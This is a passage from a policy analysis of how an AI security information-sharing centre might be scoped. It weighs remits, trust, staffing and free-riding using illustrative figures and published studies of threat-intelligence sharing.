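A centre with a broad remit sends all 1,000 reports to every member. One with a narrow remit sends each member only the 300 reports about flaws in models and training data. A subdivided centre accepts all 1,000 but sends each member only those that seem to match its systems. In this example, its sorting lets through 90 per cent of the useful reports and 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones.

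| Member | Broad: missed / irrelevant | Narrow: missed / irrelevant | Subdivided: missed / irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 0 / 690 | 70 / 60 | 31 / 69 |
| Hospital | 0 / 720 | 210 / 230 | 28 / 72 |
| Water company | 0 / 790 | 210 / 300 | 21 / 79 |

The zeros under "broad" are correct only if members read every report. At five minutes each, reading all 1,000 would take the hospital 83 hours a year. If it can spare only 27 hours, it can read 324 reports, which is the number that the subdivided centre would send it. A random 324 of the broad centre's reports would include about 91 of the 280 useful ones, so the hospital would miss about 189. Because the act doesn't oblige members to act on reports, the unread ones wouldn't add to the hospital's liability under that law.

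The narrow centre looks worst for the hospital and the water company if we assume they have no other source. But if their industry ISACs already send them every useful report of an AI-enabled attack, neither misses anything. The water company then has no reason to join the narrow centre. The hospital might join for 70 useful reports, if it is willing to sort through 230 others. The narrow remit works well for the developer even without another source.

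The subdivided centre depends on accurate labels. If mislabelling kept more than 23 per cent of the useful reports from the developer, the developer would miss more than the 70 it misses under the narrow remit. Labelling the supplier handbook as poisoning, for example, would keep the warning from the hospital. The narrow centre also has to sort reports to decide which to accept, and the example favours it by assuming that it makes no mistakes.

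### Trust and expertise

The number of members affects what they are willing to share. Suppose each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a given secret. The chance of a leak is then about 0.6 per cent with six recipients and 26 per cent with 300 (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). If the centre used levels of access, as Gekker and colleagues suggest, and gave the full details to only 20 organisations, the risk would be about 2 per cent.

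The type of member matters as well as the number. Hospitals may be wary of describing an attack in front of the company that sold them the AI product, especially if they are thinking of suing it. Developers may be wary of reporting a flaw in front of customers who could use the report to demand their money back. A centre that admits both needs rules against using shared reports in such disputes, or separate groups in which each side can speak freely. The act doesn't provide those rules, because it leaves existing contracts and terms of service in force.

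A broad remit also makes staffing harder. Suppose, again using invented figures, that checking a flaw in a model takes four hours of repeated attempts and checking an AI-enabled attack takes half an hour. The 200 reports of model flaws in the example would take 800 hours, or about half of one analyst's year, while the 700 AI-enabled attacks would take 350 hours. The largest category therefore needn't take the most time. A manager who hired in proportion to the number of reports would employ mostly phishing specialists and too few people to check jailbreaks promptly.

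A narrow centre could spend its whole budget on people who understand models, but it would depend heavily on them. If only one person there could check poisoned data, that work would stop if they resigned. Developers already employ most people with these skills and could lend some to the centre, but the lent staff would need to keep rivals' secrets from their own employers, which brings back the problem of trust.

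### What practitioners find difficult

No AI-ISAC is operating, so the available evidence comes from ordinary threat sharing. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 academic papers in September 2026. They found 44 on collecting data about attacks, 71 on using intelligence that others had shared, and only 16 on producing and sharing it, with eight papers counted in two groups. They also cite an earlier measurement in which 67 per cent of security vendors analysed threats but only 17 per cent shared intelligence, which means that at most about a quarter of the vendors analysing threats shared any.

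The 17 per cent figure doesn't show why the others keep quiet, but a survey by Vasan and colleagues gives some clues. They asked 18 practitioners at five organisations about their work, and respondents could choose several answers.

| Difficulty in producing or sharing intelligence | Practitioners who reported it |
|---|---|
| Keeping private information out of shared reports | 17 of 18 |
| Finding the relevant events in noisy records | 13 of 18 |
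| Matching what happened to standard lists of techniques | 10 of 18 |
| Converting reports into the formats that different channels require | 7 of 18 |

The work was mostly done by hand or with simple scripts, and only three of the 18 used language models. This matters for a centre's remit because each additional body that wants a report may require another format and another round of removing private details.

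Automation could reduce this burden. Vasan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed attacks. The models produced STIX files that preserved the analysts' findings. When prompted to put privacy first, they also found nearly all the victim-identifying details the researchers had planted. But they recovered only a fraction of the indicators and were poor at judging which details a recipient would need, though newer models may do better.

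The survey is small, and all its participants came from organisations with dedicated threat intelligence teams. Most hospitals and water companies would probably find the work harder. Poisoning and model extraction would also make the first difficulty worse, since the evidence can include trade secrets and innocent customers' data.

### What measurements of threat feeds found

Three studies have measured what subscribers to threat intelligence receive. One of them, *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019), compared 47 feeds of suspicious network addresses and 8 feeds of malware fingerprints. Most entries appeared in only one feed. The feeds also missed most of the addresses that an independent sensor network detected scanning the internet. Large feeds weren't reliably better than small ones.

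Paying for intelligence didn't solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial suppliers. For 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track, their indicators overlapped by only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent on average. When both had the same indicator, one typically published it about a month after the other. The researchers also interviewed 14 professionals who used such services and found that poor coverage bothered them less than expected. They most wanted to save their analysts' time. This supports the assumption in the worked example that reading time, rather than the supply of reports, often limits a member.

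The third study comes closest to an experiment on remit. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that set out to list web domains criminals were using to exploit the pandemic. To avoid blocking harmless sites, the group checked submissions with VirusTotal, a service that shows whether existing security products flag a domain as malicious. This kept false alarms low but also excluded many new domains that the products didn't yet recognise. The list drifted towards ordinary phishing, and only 1.4 to 3.6 per cent of it concerned COVID-19.

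Existing systems for detecting abuse had already detected 58.4 per cent of the domains on the full list when the group added them, but only 25.1 per cent of the small part related to COVID-19. The group therefore contributed most when it kept to its own subject. An AI-ISAC with a broad remit could drift in the same way, towards AI-enabled phishing, which is plentiful and easy to confirm, and away from flaws in models, which are rare and hard to check. If the centre accepted only what existing scanners recognised, it would reject most reports of jailbreaks and poisoned datasets, which members can't easily get elsewhere.

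Some of these findings don't carry over to AI. The studies counted network addresses, domains and file fingerprints, which exist in huge numbers and often go out of date within days. A jailbreak may work for months on several companies' models. Low overlap between feeds is a reason to subscribe to many of them, but a single AI centre could cover much of the field if it persuaded all of the handful of companies that build the largest models to report. Unlike AI companies, the pandemic volunteers also had no trade secrets to protect.

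### Free-riding and who should contribute

Economists have studied why companies take part in ISACs without contributing. *Sharing information on computer systems security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents a mathematical model in which each company chooses how much to spend on security. When companies share what they learn, each can reach the same level of security for less money, but each gains even more if it uses the others' information and keeps its own to itself. If they all do this, they spend too little on security overall. In the model, a centre therefore needs some reward for contributing or penalty for not contributing.

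In the earlier example, suppose that a useful report is worth $50 to a member and that writing a report costs $1,000. In the subdivided centre, the developer receives 279 useful reports a year, worth $13,950, and the water company receives 189, worth $9,450. If the centre requires ten reports a year from every member, each member has to spend $10,000, so the developer stays and the water company leaves. A requirement of five reports a year would keep both. Under a narrow remit, the water company would receive nothing useful, so any reporting requirement would make it leave.

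Competition may make sharing more attractive. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) used game theory to study competing companies. They found that sharing was more valuable when the companies' products were closer substitutes, and that companies which shared more also invested more in security. AI developers sell fairly similar products, so this could help explain why they share through the Frontier Model Forum. But their model leaves out the main imbalance in AI security, which is that developers hold most of the evidence about misuse and flaws, while hospitals and water companies need it but have little to offer in return. A rule that rewards mutual exchange would therefore favour a centre limited to developers.

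Developers might have other reasons to contribute to a wider centre, such as keeping customers or avoiding stricter laws. The centre could also accept different contributions from different members. A hospital could confirm whether a warning applied to its systems, or report near misses with the AI products it had bought, giving developers information they can't get from their own logs.

Whether a centre can require contributions depends partly on who runs it. MITRE discourages free-riding by considering organisations for membership after they submit an incident. The 2015 sharing act doesn't permit a federal agency to demand information from a company, or to withhold indicators from it because it has provided none. If DHS ran the AI-ISAC itself, it would have to persuade companies to contribute, whereas a private centre could require contributions in its membership contract.
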